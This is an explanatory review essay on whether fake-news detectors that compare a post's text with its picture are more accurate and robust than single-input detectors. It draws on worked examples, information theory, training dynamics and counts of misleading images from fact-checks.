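# Does Comparing Text with Images Make Fake-News Detectors More Robust?

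## What the detectors do and what robustness means

A fake-news detector is a machine-learning model that labels a post or news item as true or misleading. Many detectors use two modalities, or kinds of input: the words of a post and the picture attached to it. Their designers argue that a model that can compare the two will catch contradictions that a text-only or image-only model misses, and so make fewer mistakes and be harder to fool. Pictures are common enough in disputed claims for this to matter. *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2023) examined 9,255 claims from fact-checking sites and found that about 20% involved images and another 8% video. It also cites evidence that readers find a claim more credible when a photograph comes with it.

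### A photograph from the wrong year

In June 2022 the climate activist Greta Thunberg spoke at the Glastonbury music festival in England. Within days people were sharing a photograph of the festival site strewn with rubbish. One post, reproduced in Full Fact's *Old image of Glastonbury aftermath re-emerges on social media* (2022), presented it as the aftermath of a festival "where they all cheered in support of Greta Thunberg". The photograph is genuine and shows Glastonbury, but it dates from 2015. Snopes' *Does Photo Show Trash at Glastonbury After Greta Thunberg’s Speech?* lists similar cases, including litter photographs that people wrongly tied to a 2019 climate protest in London's Hyde Park. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) uses the Glastonbury post as an opening example for its test set of image-caption pairs.

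The post deceives by pairing its text with a picture that passes off litter from 2015 as litter from 2022. A model that sees only the picture has no evidence of this, because the place is real and the picture has no traces of editing. A model that sees only the text has little more evidence, since Thunberg did speak and the crowd does leave a great deal of rubbish behind every year. The post's claim that she "was flown in" is false, as she came by train, but that error has no bearing on the picture, and spotting it takes knowledge of her travel arrangements.

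Comparing the text with the picture does not obviously help either, because they agree. The text describes the aftermath of Glastonbury, and that is what the picture shows. *MOMENTA* (2026), which proposes a detector of this family, acknowledges that text and image can be consistent with each other and still misrepresent the event together. The fact-checkers got the date from outside the post. O'Rourke (2022), in *Photo from 2015 wrongly described as showing aftermath of Greta Thunberg speech*, ran a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of the same picture online, and Full Fact asked the agency that owns the photograph.

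### Four ways to mislead

Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of post that are easy to confuse. A **miscaptioned image** is a genuine image with a false text about what it shows. Their example is a photograph of a railway bridge that collapsed into water in Murmansk, in northern Russia, in June 2020. It circulated with text claiming that the collapse happened in 2022, during the war between Russia and Ukraine. An **out-of-context pair** is a genuine image and a true text that mislead because they do not belong together. The researchers created one by pairing the true text about Murmansk with a photograph of another collapsed railway bridge, in Chile.

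By these definitions, the Glastonbury post is a miscaptioned image. But *NepOOC-M* (2026), which presents a Nepali-English test set, applies "out-of-context" to any authentic image whose caption removes it from its original setting, which would include the Glastonbury post. Accuracy on "out-of-context" posts may therefore measure different things in different papers.

An **altered or generated image** can put the falsehood in the picture itself. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of manipulated pictures of Donald Trump's arrest. But generated images are not always false. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 15,154 Chinese posts, each labelled separately for whether the content is true and whether a model generated any of it. Some of the generated pictures correctly illustrate true news, while others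 are there to fit a false story.

The last type is **false text with a decorative picture**. The example in *VERITE* is a claim about dead people voting, beside an image that only suits the theme. The claim would still be false without the image. Such posts are one-sided, or "asymmetric" in Papadopoulos and colleagues' term. An altered picture with a caption that only repeats what it shows is also one-sided, but there the text is the decoration.

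Comparing text with images should help most with out-of-context pairs, because each half is true and only the relation between them is wrong. Even there, the mismatch has to be visible. To tell a bridge in Chile from one in Murmansk, a detector needs some clue in the landscape or the construction. With a miscaptioned image, it depends on the error: the picture can contradict a post that describes a concert as a protest, but it usually contains no evidence that the year is wrong. Comparison helps little with an altered image, because it was normally made to match the story and the evidence is in the pixels. It helps even less with a decorative picture, because plenty of true news also runs beside loosely related stock photographs.

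The four types do not cover everything, and the boundaries between them are unclear. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, sorted misleading posts from the social network X into 25 mechanisms. When two expert annotators labelled the same posts, they agreed on the broad mechanism only 65% of the time. The largest group in that data, which the four types leave out, is "slanted" posts, where the text identifies the picture correctly but draws a false or exaggerated conclusion from it. One such post said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI app, was banned on all Apple and Google devices, but the attached screenshot of a news item reported a block on their app stores in Italy and some other countries. Comparing the text with the image could catch this if the detector can read words inside pictures.

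### From a post to a verdict

Most of these detectors share one basic design, which *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) examines part by part. A text encoder, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text, turns the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents them. An image encoder does the same for the picture. In the detector that Papadopoulos and colleagues use, each embedding has 768 numbers. A fusion step combines the two embeddings, and a classifier, trained on posts with known labels, uses the result to predict the post's label.

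Fusion can happen at several points. Sharma and Patil's "early" fusion concatenates the text and image embeddings and feeds the result to a classifier. Their "mid" fusion trains one classifier on text and another on images, then trains a final classifier on both sets of scores. "Late" fusion does the same but uses the two classifiers' probabilities instead of their scores.

Nothing in this design forces the detector to compare anything. Take the simplest classifier, which multiplies every number in the combined list by a weight and adds up the results:

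score = (contribution of the text) + (contribution of the image) + constant

The detector flags a post when the score passes some threshold. A given text adds the same amount to the score whichever picture accompanies it. Suppose two bridges each have a true text and a photograph. Pairing each text with its own photograph makes two true posts, and swapping the photographs makes two misleading ones. Both pairs of posts contain the same texts and photographs, so their scores add up to the same total. No choice of weights can therefore put both misleading posts above the threshold and both true posts below it, so the detector must get at least one of the four posts wrong even though it reads both inputs.

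To get all four right, a detector has to compute something that depends on both text and image jointly, such as how similar their embeddings are. This is cross-checking, which means judging a post by whether its text and image agree. In their review of earlier work, Shen and colleagues make much the same distinction between methods that merge the two representations and methods that explicitly model whether text and image match.

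When reading results, it is easy to overlook the difference between using both text and images and comparing the two. Logistic regression, one of the three classifiers that Sharma and Patil tested, adds up the evidence from each input separately, so any accuracy it gained from the second input did not come from comparing them. It averaged 78.1% accuracy over their three datasets. XGBoost, a method built from decision trees that can in principle respond to combinations of text and image, averaged 77.9%, and the gap was not statistically significant.

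### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 posts, of which 100 are misleading. The figures are invented.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading post | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| True post | 90 (false positives) | 810 | 900 |

A false positive is a true post that the detector flags, and a false negative is a misleading post that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are misleading, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of misleading posts that the detector catches, here 80%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 890 of 1,000, or 89%.

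That 89% is lower than the 90% a detector would score by never flagging anything. The test set in *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is also unbalanced, with 1,796 real and 515 fake images, so always answering "real" gives an accuracy of 77.72%. The paper relies instead on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one number for each label and then averages over the labels. Always answering "real" scores 43.73% on that measure.

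Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on the proportion of posts that are misleading. The detector in the table catches 80% of misleading posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On a test set that is half misleading, its precision would be 89%. If only one post in a hundred were misleading, the same detector's precision would be below 8%. Test sets often contain a high proportion of misleading posts, which raises precision. COSMOS, which Papadopoulos and colleagues examine, has 850 true and 850 misleading pairs. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, recommends that accuracy figures be accompanied by realistic test sets and account for the rates of both kinds of error.

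Which error is worse depends on the use. Sharma and Patil make precision their main measure because wrongly flagging true posts can be harmful. A service that only passes suspicious posts on to human reviewers might well prefer recall.

### Robust against what

NIST, following an international standard, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". The definition does not specify which circumstances, and a detector can handle one kind of change but fail badly under another. Researchers who study these detectors use the word in at least four senses.

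A detector is robust to deliberate changes if it still gives the right answer when someone edits the text or image to fool it, for instance by shifting pixel values too slightly for a viewer to notice. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) calls this adversarial robustness and distinguishes it from robustness to changes without malicious intent, such as image compression or gradual drift over time.

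To measure *accuracy under benchmark shift*, researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Sharma and Patil do this with three datasets, one of mixed sources, one of AI-generated news and one of articles with images, without adjusting the detector in between. The shift comes from differences in topics, sources and kinds of falsehood, not from an adversary.

One kind of robustness is accuracy on rewritten or generated content, where a model supplies new words or a new picture but the facts stay the same. For part of their collection, Shen and colleagues had models write new text for true stories from the stories' photographs, and three reviewers checked that the text was factually consistent with the source. A robust detector should still classify such a post as true.

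*Accuracy when a modality is missing.* Posts lose their picture or their text through cropping, reposting and platform restrictions. Qian and colleagues point out that this can change the correct verdict, so a robust detector may need to change its answer. If the out-of-context pair above loses its picture of the Chilean bridge, only a true statement about Murmansk remains, and a detector that still labels the post "misleading" is wrong. If the text is false and the picture is decorative, the correct verdict stays the same without the picture.

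A claim that a detector is "more robust" also needs a baseline. The fair one is the best available detector that uses only text or only images, trained on the same data and tested on the same posts. Beating a text-only model proves little if an image-only model would have done even better. Showing that the comparison itself helps, and not just the second input, requires another baseline that takes both inputs but only adds up their contributions.

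A claim about robustness should report both how much a detector's accuracy falls and how accurate it remains. A detector that drops from 95% to 70% loses far more accuracy than one that drops from 75% to 68%, but it is still the more accurate one. The testable question is whether, on a stated mix of posts and after a stated change, a detector that compares text with images makes fewer errors than the best detector that sees only text or only images.

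## Why comparing text and image should help, and when it cannot

In *When Local Semantics Disagree*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a case typical of those who design detectors that compare text with images. They argue that a single similarity score misses small contradictions between the two, such as a scene whose mood does not fit the words, and that a detector should look for these piece by piece. Such designs rest on a more general argument about information, which is correct under conditions that real detectors seldom meet.

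### The information argument

Suppose someone knew exactly how often every combination of text and picture occurs among true and misleading posts, and these frequencies never changed. The best possible detector would give each post the more probable label. It would still make mistakes wherever the same content is sometimes true and sometimes misleading. The share of these unavoidable mistakes is the Bayes error. Write E(T) for the Bayes error when the detector sees only the text, E(I) when it sees only the image, and E(T, I) when it sees both. Then

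E(T, I) ≤ the smaller of E(T) and E(I)

because a detector with both inputs can always ignore one of them. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves a more general result: processing data, which includes throwing part of it away, never lowers the Bayes error. Its theorem also covers when the error stays the same. For posts, adding the picture lowers the error only if some text occurs both with pictures that make "misleading" the likelier label and with pictures that make "true" the likelier one. If a claim about dead people voting is false beside any picture, the picture cannot improve on an ideal reading of the text.

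Out-of-context pairs are the opposite extreme. Suppose the four pairings of text and photograph in the example of the two railway bridges are equally common. A text-only or image-only detector can then do no better than guess. A detector that can tell whether the text and photograph belong together makes no mistakes, so the Bayes error drops from 50% to zero.

*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) divides the information that two inputs carry about a label into redundancy (R), which both inputs contain, uniqueness (U₁ and U₂), which only one of them contains, and synergy (S), which emerges only when the inputs are considered jointly. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) sets out how these relate to mutual information, written I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

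R + U₁ = I(X₁; Y)

R + U₂ = I(X₂; Y)

U₁ + S = I(X₁; Y | X₂)

In the bridge example, neither input alone reduces uncertainty about the label, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero. Once the photograph is known, the text determines the label, which provides one bit of information, all of it synergy (S = 1). Synergy depends on how texts and images are paired, so statistics that link each input to the label separately cannot reveal it, and here they would make both inputs look useless.

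This reasoning applies to the best possible detector under known, unchanging conditions. A real detector learns from a limited number of examples, and training may not find the best available rule. Conditions can also change after training, and some people write posts to evade detection. Any of these problems can make a detector that uses both text and images less accurate than one that reads only the text.

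### Agreement is not truth

Many cross-checking designs also assume that true posts have matching pictures. *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection* (2025) criticises earlier methods on this point, since posts whose text and image disagree can be truthful or deceptive. The possibilities look like this:

| | Image matches the text | Image does not match the text |
|---|---|---|
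| **Text is true** | Usually an accurate post, but misleading if the picture contains an altered detail | Misleading if readers take the picture for the event (the Chilean bridge with the Murmansk text); accurate if it is an obvious stock photograph |
| **Text is false** | Misleading: the Glastonbury post, or a rumour with a supporting picture | Misleading: the claim about dead voters beside a picture that only suits the theme |

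A detector that flags every mismatch and passes every match always misses false text paired with a matching picture. This failure is especially troublesome because the picture that lowers the mismatch score also makes the text more believable. The test set *MMFakeBench* (2024) puts such posts in their own category. The detector flags the dead-voters post only by luck.

A true text with a mismatched picture is harder to judge, because the judgment depends on what readers think the picture is. *The Paradigm Shift* (2026), a survey of the field, defines cross-modal distortion as a semantic or factual mismatch, "for example, when the text claims an event that the image does not depict". Read literally, this definition would include an accurate report of a court ruling beside a file photograph of the courthouse.

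In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on a single number, the similarity between the text and image embeddings. It reached 80.7% accuracy on NewsCLIPpings, where half of the pairs are mismatches that a program assembled from genuine news, and 70.9% on the true and out-of-context pairs in VERITE. But their similarity-based models, which also used web evidence, performed worse on miscaptioned images, because a false name or date often leaves no visible mismatch.

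Mismatch is still useful evidence if it is more common among misleading posts than among true ones. Suppose 10% of posts are misleading, and 60% of those have mismatched pictures, compared with 20% of true posts. A mismatch then triples the odds that a post is misleading, from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. If true posts had mismatched pictures just as often, a mismatch alone would leave the probability at 10%.

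### Two checks and two kinds of error

Another example with invented figures shows what such evidence adds to a text-only detector. Of 1,000 posts, 100 are misleading. A text check flags 70% of the misleading posts and 10% of the true ones, while a mismatch check flags 60% and 20%, respectively. The two checks' errors are independent.

| Rule | Misleading posts caught, of 100 | True posts flagged, of 900 | Precision |
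|---|---|---|---|
| Text check alone | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| Mismatch check alone | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Flag if either check fires | 88 | 252 | 26% |
| Flag only if both fire | 42 | 18 | 70% |

The "either" rule misses a misleading post only when both checks miss it, which happens 30% × 40% = 12% of the time, but it raises a false alarm whenever either check does. The "both" rule nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also misses many misleading posts that a single check would catch. Compared with the text check alone, each rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

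Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* applies the same logic to identity checks such as voice and fingerprint recognition. In his example, one test is wrong once in 100 times and the other once in 1,000. Combining them by either of the two rules produces 5.5 times as many errors as using the stronger test alone. Here the "both" rule makes fewer total errors than the text check, 76 against 120, but mainly because misleading posts are rare. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025), a study of medical tests, found that the best rule depends jointly on how common the disease is and on how the harm of unnecessary treatment compares with the benefit of treating the sick.

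This doesn't contradict the information argument, because each check discards information when it reduces its evidence to yes or no, before the rule combines the two answers. Those answers sort the posts into four groups. Where both checks fire, 42 of 60 posts are misleading (70%). The figure is 28 of 100 (28%) where only the text check fires, 18 of 180 (10%) where only the mismatch check fires, and 12 of 660 (about 2%) where neither does. A sensible rule flags the groups in that order up to some cutoff. Stopping after the first group gives the "both" rule, stopping after the second gives the text check alone, and stopping after the third gives the "either" rule. No rule built from these yes-or-no answers catches more misleading posts than the text check while also raising fewer false alarms.

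Graded scores make that possible. Suppose the text check rates 50 misleading and 18 true posts as strongly suspicious, 40 misleading and 180 true posts as mildly suspicious, and the rest as not suspicious. Its yes-or-no version set the threshold within the mild group, so it flagged every strongly suspicious post plus 20 misleading and 72 true posts from the mild group, for the same totals of 70 and 90 as before. A better rule flags every strongly suspicious post, but flags a mildly suspicious one only if the picture does not match the text. The mismatch check flags 24 misleading and 36 true posts in the mild group, so this rule flags 74 misleading and 54 true posts in total. It therefore catches more misleading posts than the yes-or-no text check and wrongly flags fewer true ones.

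The general result behind this comes from medical screening. McIntosh and Pepe (2002) prove in *Combining several screening tests* that, at any given rate of false positives, no score catches more cases than the probability of disease given all the test results. This is consistent with practice in biometrics, where NIST reports that many researchers found fused scores to discriminate much better than individual ones.

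The worked example makes two generous assumptions. One is that the two checks make independent mistakes. They may well share some, because the mismatch check reads the same text as the text check. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, explain how such correlations change the result. In the worst case for the "either" rule, the text check already catches every misleading post that the mismatch check catches. The rule then catches 70 posts, the same number as the text check alone, but raises at least twice as many false alarms.

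The other condition is that the probabilities behind the graded rule still hold. Suppose a platform starts attaching stock photographs to posts, and the share of true posts with mismatched pictures rises from 20% to 60%. The text check still flags 90 true posts, but the "either" rule now flags 576, and the graded rule flags 126 instead of 54. The graded rule now raises more false alarms than the text check alone. It would need new probabilities, and estimating them requires labelled posts from after the change.

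### Learning from limited data

Even if the world doesn't change, a detector has to estimate its probabilities from a finite number of examples, so its estimates are imperfect. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) describes the resulting "peaking phenomenon". Adding a feature never raises the theoretical Bayes error, but the actual error can start to rise after a certain number of features.

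Huang, Du and colleagues (2021) give the best-known formal treatment in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*. Let N be a set of inputs, say text, and M a larger set that includes it, say text and image. A model uses a mapping g to turn its inputs into an internal representation, and a mapping h to turn that representation into a label. The expected loss on new data is r, and the number of training examples is m. The proofs assume that the loss function is smooth and bounded, that the candidate models include the true mappings g* and h*, and that a model given M can ignore the extra inputs. They also assume that training finds the model with the lowest training loss.

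The central quantity measures how much loss a representation makes unavoidable, even with the best possible final step:

η(g) = min over h of r(h∘g) − r(h*∘g*)

Huang and colleagues call this "latent representation quality", although a lower value is better. Their first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

r(M) − r(N) ≤ [η(g_M) − η(g_N)] + 8L·R_m + 4C/√m + 2C·√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)

Here g_M and g_N are the learned representations, L describes the smoothness of the loss and C its size, and R_m measures how easily the larger family of models can fit random labels. All the terms after the bracket normally shrink as m grows, so with plenty of data the comparison depends mainly on which set of inputs yields the better representation.

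A second theorem puts an upper limit on η, made up of the training loss and terms for the model's complexity. It leads to a rule for when to add inputs:

training loss with N − training loss with M ≥ √(K_M/m) − √(K_N/m)

where K_M and K_N are the complexities of the two families of models. The extra input has to reduce the training loss by more than the added complexity costs, and that cost is largest when examples are few.

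These theorems don't fully support the title. The second theorem only limits how bad each representation can be, so the one with the lower limit may still be the worse of the two. The researchers prove that the larger set gives a representation at least as good, but only for the case where both mappings are linear, and they leave the general case open. A linear model adds up the contributions of its inputs, so the linear case excludes the kind of comparison that out-of-context pairs require.

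Their experiment on recognising six emotions in recordings of actors shows both sides of the trade-off. With all 13,200 training examples, a text-only model reached 49.9% accuracy and a model with text, audio and video reached 53.9%. With only about 13 examples, the three-input model scored 32.2%, below both two-input models (34.3% and 38.4%) but above text alone (29.1%). Scores varied by several points between runs, so the ranking at that size is uncertain.

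Later theory states the conditions more explicitly. *A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (2023) proves that using several modalities has an advantage when they are both connected and different from each other. The advantage appears mainly when data are limited, because learning from a single modality is hard to beat when data are plentiful. In the paper's motivating example, each input exactly determines the other, which is far from true of news texts and their pictures. *Quantifying Multimodal Capabilities* (2026) finds better error bounds for several modalities "in the vast majority of cases", but its task is learning which pairs of items are similar, not detecting fake news.

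### When one input crowds out the other

The 2021 theorems assume that training succeeds, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails in practice. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studies those failures by following gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its training loss.

In their model, each class has a characteristic feature in each modality. Usually that feature stands out. With a small probability μ₁ in the first modality and μ₂ in the second, it is too weak, and features of other classes drown it. The network encodes each modality with one layer of artificial neurons and adds the results, so the score for class j is

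f_j = Σ σ(w·X₁) + Σ σ(v·X₂)

where X₁ and X₂ are the two inputs, w and v are learned weights that start at random values, and σ is a function that passes on strong positive signals and suppresses the rest.

A network trained on modality r alone reaches zero training error and a test error of about μ_r, so it fails almost only where its input is too weak. The jointly trained network also reaches zero training error. But for each class it learns the feature of only one modality well. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each modality wins, which add up to nearly 1, then

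joint test error ≈ p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

This is an average, so it cannot be meaningfully lower than the smaller of μ₁ and μ₂. As an invented example, suppose text is too weak 5% of the time and images 20%, and text wins for 70% of classes. The joint network then errs 9.5% of the time, compared with 5% for text alone. A network that used whichever input was clear would err only when both were weak, or 1% of the time if the weaknesses were independent.

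The competition begins because the random starting weights happen to fit one modality's feature slightly better. Early in training, a feature's strength Γ grows at each step by an amount proportional to Γ^(q−1), with q at least 3, so a small lead widens quickly. By the time the leading feature is strong, the other has hardly grown. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) derives a simpler version in which text has the clearer signal. The image encoder learns at a rate proportional to the remaining prediction error, so it stops improving once the text has removed most of that error, even if it is still poor.

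Huang and colleagues observed the pattern in a network that classified items from text and images. A text-only network outperformed it. For some classes, including "fabric" and "business", the image encoder from joint training had an accuracy of zero, although a network trained only on images had learned something about those classes.

The theorem may not fully carry over to fake-news detectors. Its network only adds up its inputs, and in its data each modality is usually sufficient alone. Neither is true of a detector that looks for out-of-context pairs. If every misleading post were such a pair, neither modality alone would easily predict the label, so neither would have an advantage over the other in training. But if the training data is mixed and the text alone identifies most of the misleading posts, learning from the text will remove most of the error and leave little to drive learning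 of the comparison. Pretrained encoders should reduce this problem, as the 2022 paper suggests, although the classifier on top can still rely on just one of them.

Training the modalities separately avoids the competition between them. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) proves that joint training can learn fewer features from each modality than separate training does, so an ensemble of separately trained single-modality models can perform better. It also proves that joint training performs better in another case. An ensemble does not help with out-of-context pairs, because each single-modality model performs at chance on them.

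*MOSAIC* (2026) lists several of the remedies researchers have tried, including slowing the dominant modality's learning, restarting the weaker encoder and randomly withholding one input during training, but notes that most tests used audio and video. According to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a model can rely on one modality for part of training and develop a lasting bias that slowing the dominant modality does not fully correct. As of November 2026, *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) still describes jointly trained networks as often performing worse than their best single-modality component.

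### What an attacker has to change

Adding a second input may not force an attacker to fool both, although designers often give this as another reason to add one. The same claim has a long history in biometrics. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, object that a second input also adds points of attack, and that beating only some of the inputs may be enough. In their face and fingerprint recognition system, faking either one sharply raised the rate at which intruders got in.

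When each check gives a yes-or-no result, the number of checks an attacker must fool depends on how the detector combines them. If it flags a post only when both checks fire, fooling one is enough to get a misleading post through. If it flags a post when either fires, the attacker must fool every check that would fire. In the worked example, the "either" rule caught 88 misleading posts, but both checks fired on only 42 of them. The other 46 would get through if the attacker fooled a single check. Someone who wants to get a true post flagged needs only one check to fire under the "either" rule, but needs two under the "both" rule.

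For graded scores, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derive how large a change a detector is guaranteed to withstand. They study a network that joins two embeddings and applies a linear classifier. Let D be the lead of the correct label over its closest rival. For each modality, let s = c × τ, where c is the weight of that modality in the decision and τ limits how fast its evidence can change as the input changes. No change smaller than these sizes can flip the verdict:

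both inputs changed: D / √(s₁² + s₂²)

only input 1 changed: D / s₁

Suppose D = 10, s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 3. The guaranteed safe distance is 2.5 if the attacker changes only the first input, 3.3 if only the second, and 2.0 if both, so spreading the changes helps the attacker somewhat. If s₂ is 0.4 instead, the distance for both is 2.49, almost the same as for the first input alone, so the attacker can ignore the second input. Crowding out makes this more likely because it gives the preferred modality a large weight, and that modality may not be the sturdier one.

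These distances are guaranteed minimums, so an actual attack may need a larger change. They also suit pixels better than words, which cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022) proves a weaker result about fusion networks, that changing one modality alone flips the verdict for some samples. Experiments are needed to find out how many samples this affects.

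Comparison can also help the defender. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) trains a network to detect and discount an input that does not match the others. This suits a vehicle whose sensors all observe the same truck, because a sensor whose reading doesn't match the rest is probably faulty or under attack. The method assumes that the attacker controls only one input. *MMCert* (2024) develops provable defences against an attacker who can change every modality, each within its own limit.

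The second assumption fits news posts better, since whoever writes a misleading post normally chooses both the words and the picture. They can remove a visible mismatch by changing whichever is easier, often by finding a picture that better matches the same false text.

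## How often true and false posts match their pictures

The worked example assumed that 60% of misleading posts and 20% of true posts have mismatched pictures. Nobody appears to have measured the real rates on a representative sample of posts. Several large counts of misleading posts provide some evidence about the first rate, but there is much less evidence about true posts.

### Pictures in misleading posts

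The largest count by human raters comes from *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a project that Google researchers ran with several fact-checking organisations. Over two years, 83 trained raters worked through 135,838 English-language fact-checks, most published between 2016 and late 2023. They assumed each fact-check was correct and recorded how the picture supported the false claim.

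Most misleading pictures were presented in a false context: the post gave the wrong date, place, identity or circumstances for an image that was often unaltered. This category includes miscaptioned images and probably most out-of-context pairs, and it was the most common in every period with enough data. Pictures that only carried a written claim, such as a slogan on a plain background, were the second most common, and altered or generated pictures were the least common. AI-generated images were rare until early 2023, but by the end of that year they were nearly as common as conventional photo edits.

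*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports a later count based on Community Notes, the system through which X users write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. The researchers collected notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that described a post as misleading and mentioned a picture or video. They then sorted the posts into three types using keyword rules and a vision-language model, a large general model that takes text and images and answers in text.

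| | Images (66,135) | Videos (86,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, in a misleading context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

When the researchers checked 600 of these labels by hand, they agreed with 91–95% of the image labels and 87–91% of the video labels. Over the period, the number of AI-generated posts rose steadily while the number of edited ones stayed fairly stable. Generated pictures also drew more attention. In an average month, they were 1.56 times as common among the top 1% of image posts by engagement as among all image posts, compared with 0.91 times for genuine pictures in a misleading context. Generated pictures therefore make up a larger share of what readers see than the table suggests.

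Fact-checkers report a similar rise. Full Fact suspected AI in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those it published in October 2025 (*Annual Review 2025*). The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) counted AI-made or AI-altered content in 252 of 1,605 fact-checks across Europe for December 2025, or 16%, then a record. The share was 15% in September 2026, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026). These percentages are not comparable with the table because they are shares of all fact-checks, including checks of purely written claims.

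ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 31% of 2,189 claims from early 2026. It found the claims with search terms that included "deepfake", which favours AI cases, and classified them with a Google model. Even in this sample, old or out-of-context media (616 claims) outnumbered AI-generated images and videos, including deepfakes (503).

### What these counts leave out

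All of these figures come from posts that someone chose to check. Fact-checkers have reason to favor claims that spread widely and that evidence can settle. A claim that uses an old photograph is easy to settle when a reverse image search finds the original, so such cases may be overrepresented. Novelty also affects what gets checked. Dufour and colleagues found that the number of fact-checks per AI-generated image spiked in early 2023, around the time of a viral fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, and then fell back to an ordinary level. They removed duplicate pictures from their counts of image types, but this can't correct for pictures that nobody checked. Their sample also lacks posts that platforms have deleted, which they expect to be the more harmful ones.

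Community Notes have more authors, but a tenth of contributors write about 58% of them, according to earlier research that Chrysidis and colleagues cite. Only about 30% of the image posts in their collection had a note that got enough agreement among raters to receive a verdict. Some of the other posts may not be misleading.

Both counts also exclude most false texts with decorative pictures, the type for which comparison helps least. Dufour and colleagues' raters excluded any claim that would lose nothing without its picture, and Chrysidis and colleagues kept only posts whose notes mentioned the picture or video. It is unclear how many posts this leaves out. Dufour and colleagues found that about 80% of recent claims depended on media, but Akhtar and colleagues, using claims from the same kind of fact-check database, found that only 28.7% contained anything besides text or needed it for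 verification. Akhtar and colleagues' criterion doesn't look stricter, so the gap probably exists because the teams sampled different claims.

A post can also put a picture in a false context without a visible mismatch, and neither count recorded whether the conflict was visible. One picture in *AMMeBa* shows a figurine of a chickadee that a post presented as the world's smallest bird. A detector that can identify bird species could catch this. Another shows a petrol-price display that a post presented as accurate. The display was in testing mode, so the prices were not real, but the text and picture agree. In most of the false-context cases, the false statement was written on the picture itself, so a detector that compares only the caption with the scene would miss it.

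The 60.2% in the table therefore doesn't measure how often misleading posts mismatch their pictures, and the real rate could be far lower. Test sets such as COSMOS can't be used to find that rate either, because their makers created the mismatches by swapping pictures between captions. Dufour and colleagues point out that such swaps lack the intent and careful selection of real cases.

### Agreement scores in short news videos

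Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos*, come closer to measuring both rates. They studied 3,624 Chinese clips (the FakeSV dataset) and 1,991 English ones (FakeTT), each labelled real or fake. Their detector scores each clip from 0 to 1 on how well its text matches its pictures, its text matches its sound, and its pictures match its sound.

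In the fake Chinese clips, the average text-picture score was 0.16, while the text-sound score was 0.88. Real clips had a high text-picture score but a text-sound score of 0.50. The English clips followed the same pattern, with text-sound scores of 0.77 for fakes and 0.39 for real clips. The average picture-sound score was the same for real and fake clips, at 0.89 in Chinese and 0.86 in English. The researchers' explanation is that people who make low-effort fakes often take footage whose pictures and sound already fit together and add false subtitles or a voiceover, so the text no longer matches what the footage shows.

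The detector also combines the three scores into a global one. When the researchers ranked the clips by it and divided them into fifths, the share of fakes fell sharply as the score rose:

| Global agreement score | Fakes among Chinese clips | Fakes among English clips |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 93% | 83% |
| Second | 89% | 55% |
| Third | 76% | 17% |
| Fourth | 19% | 3% |
| Highest fifth | 5% | 7% |

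If these scores measured agreement as a viewer would judge it, the table would be strong evidence that mismatch is informative. But the detector learned the scores while training to predict the real and fake labels, so they were bound to differ between the two groups. Their formula is a further problem. For text and pictures it is

score = σ(contribution of the text + contribution of the pictures + constant)

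where σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. This is the same additive form that failed on the two railway bridges, so the score cannot reliably separate matching pairs from swapped ones. Other parts of the detector do relate the inputs to each other, but a low text-picture score may simply reflect wording that is typical of fake news.

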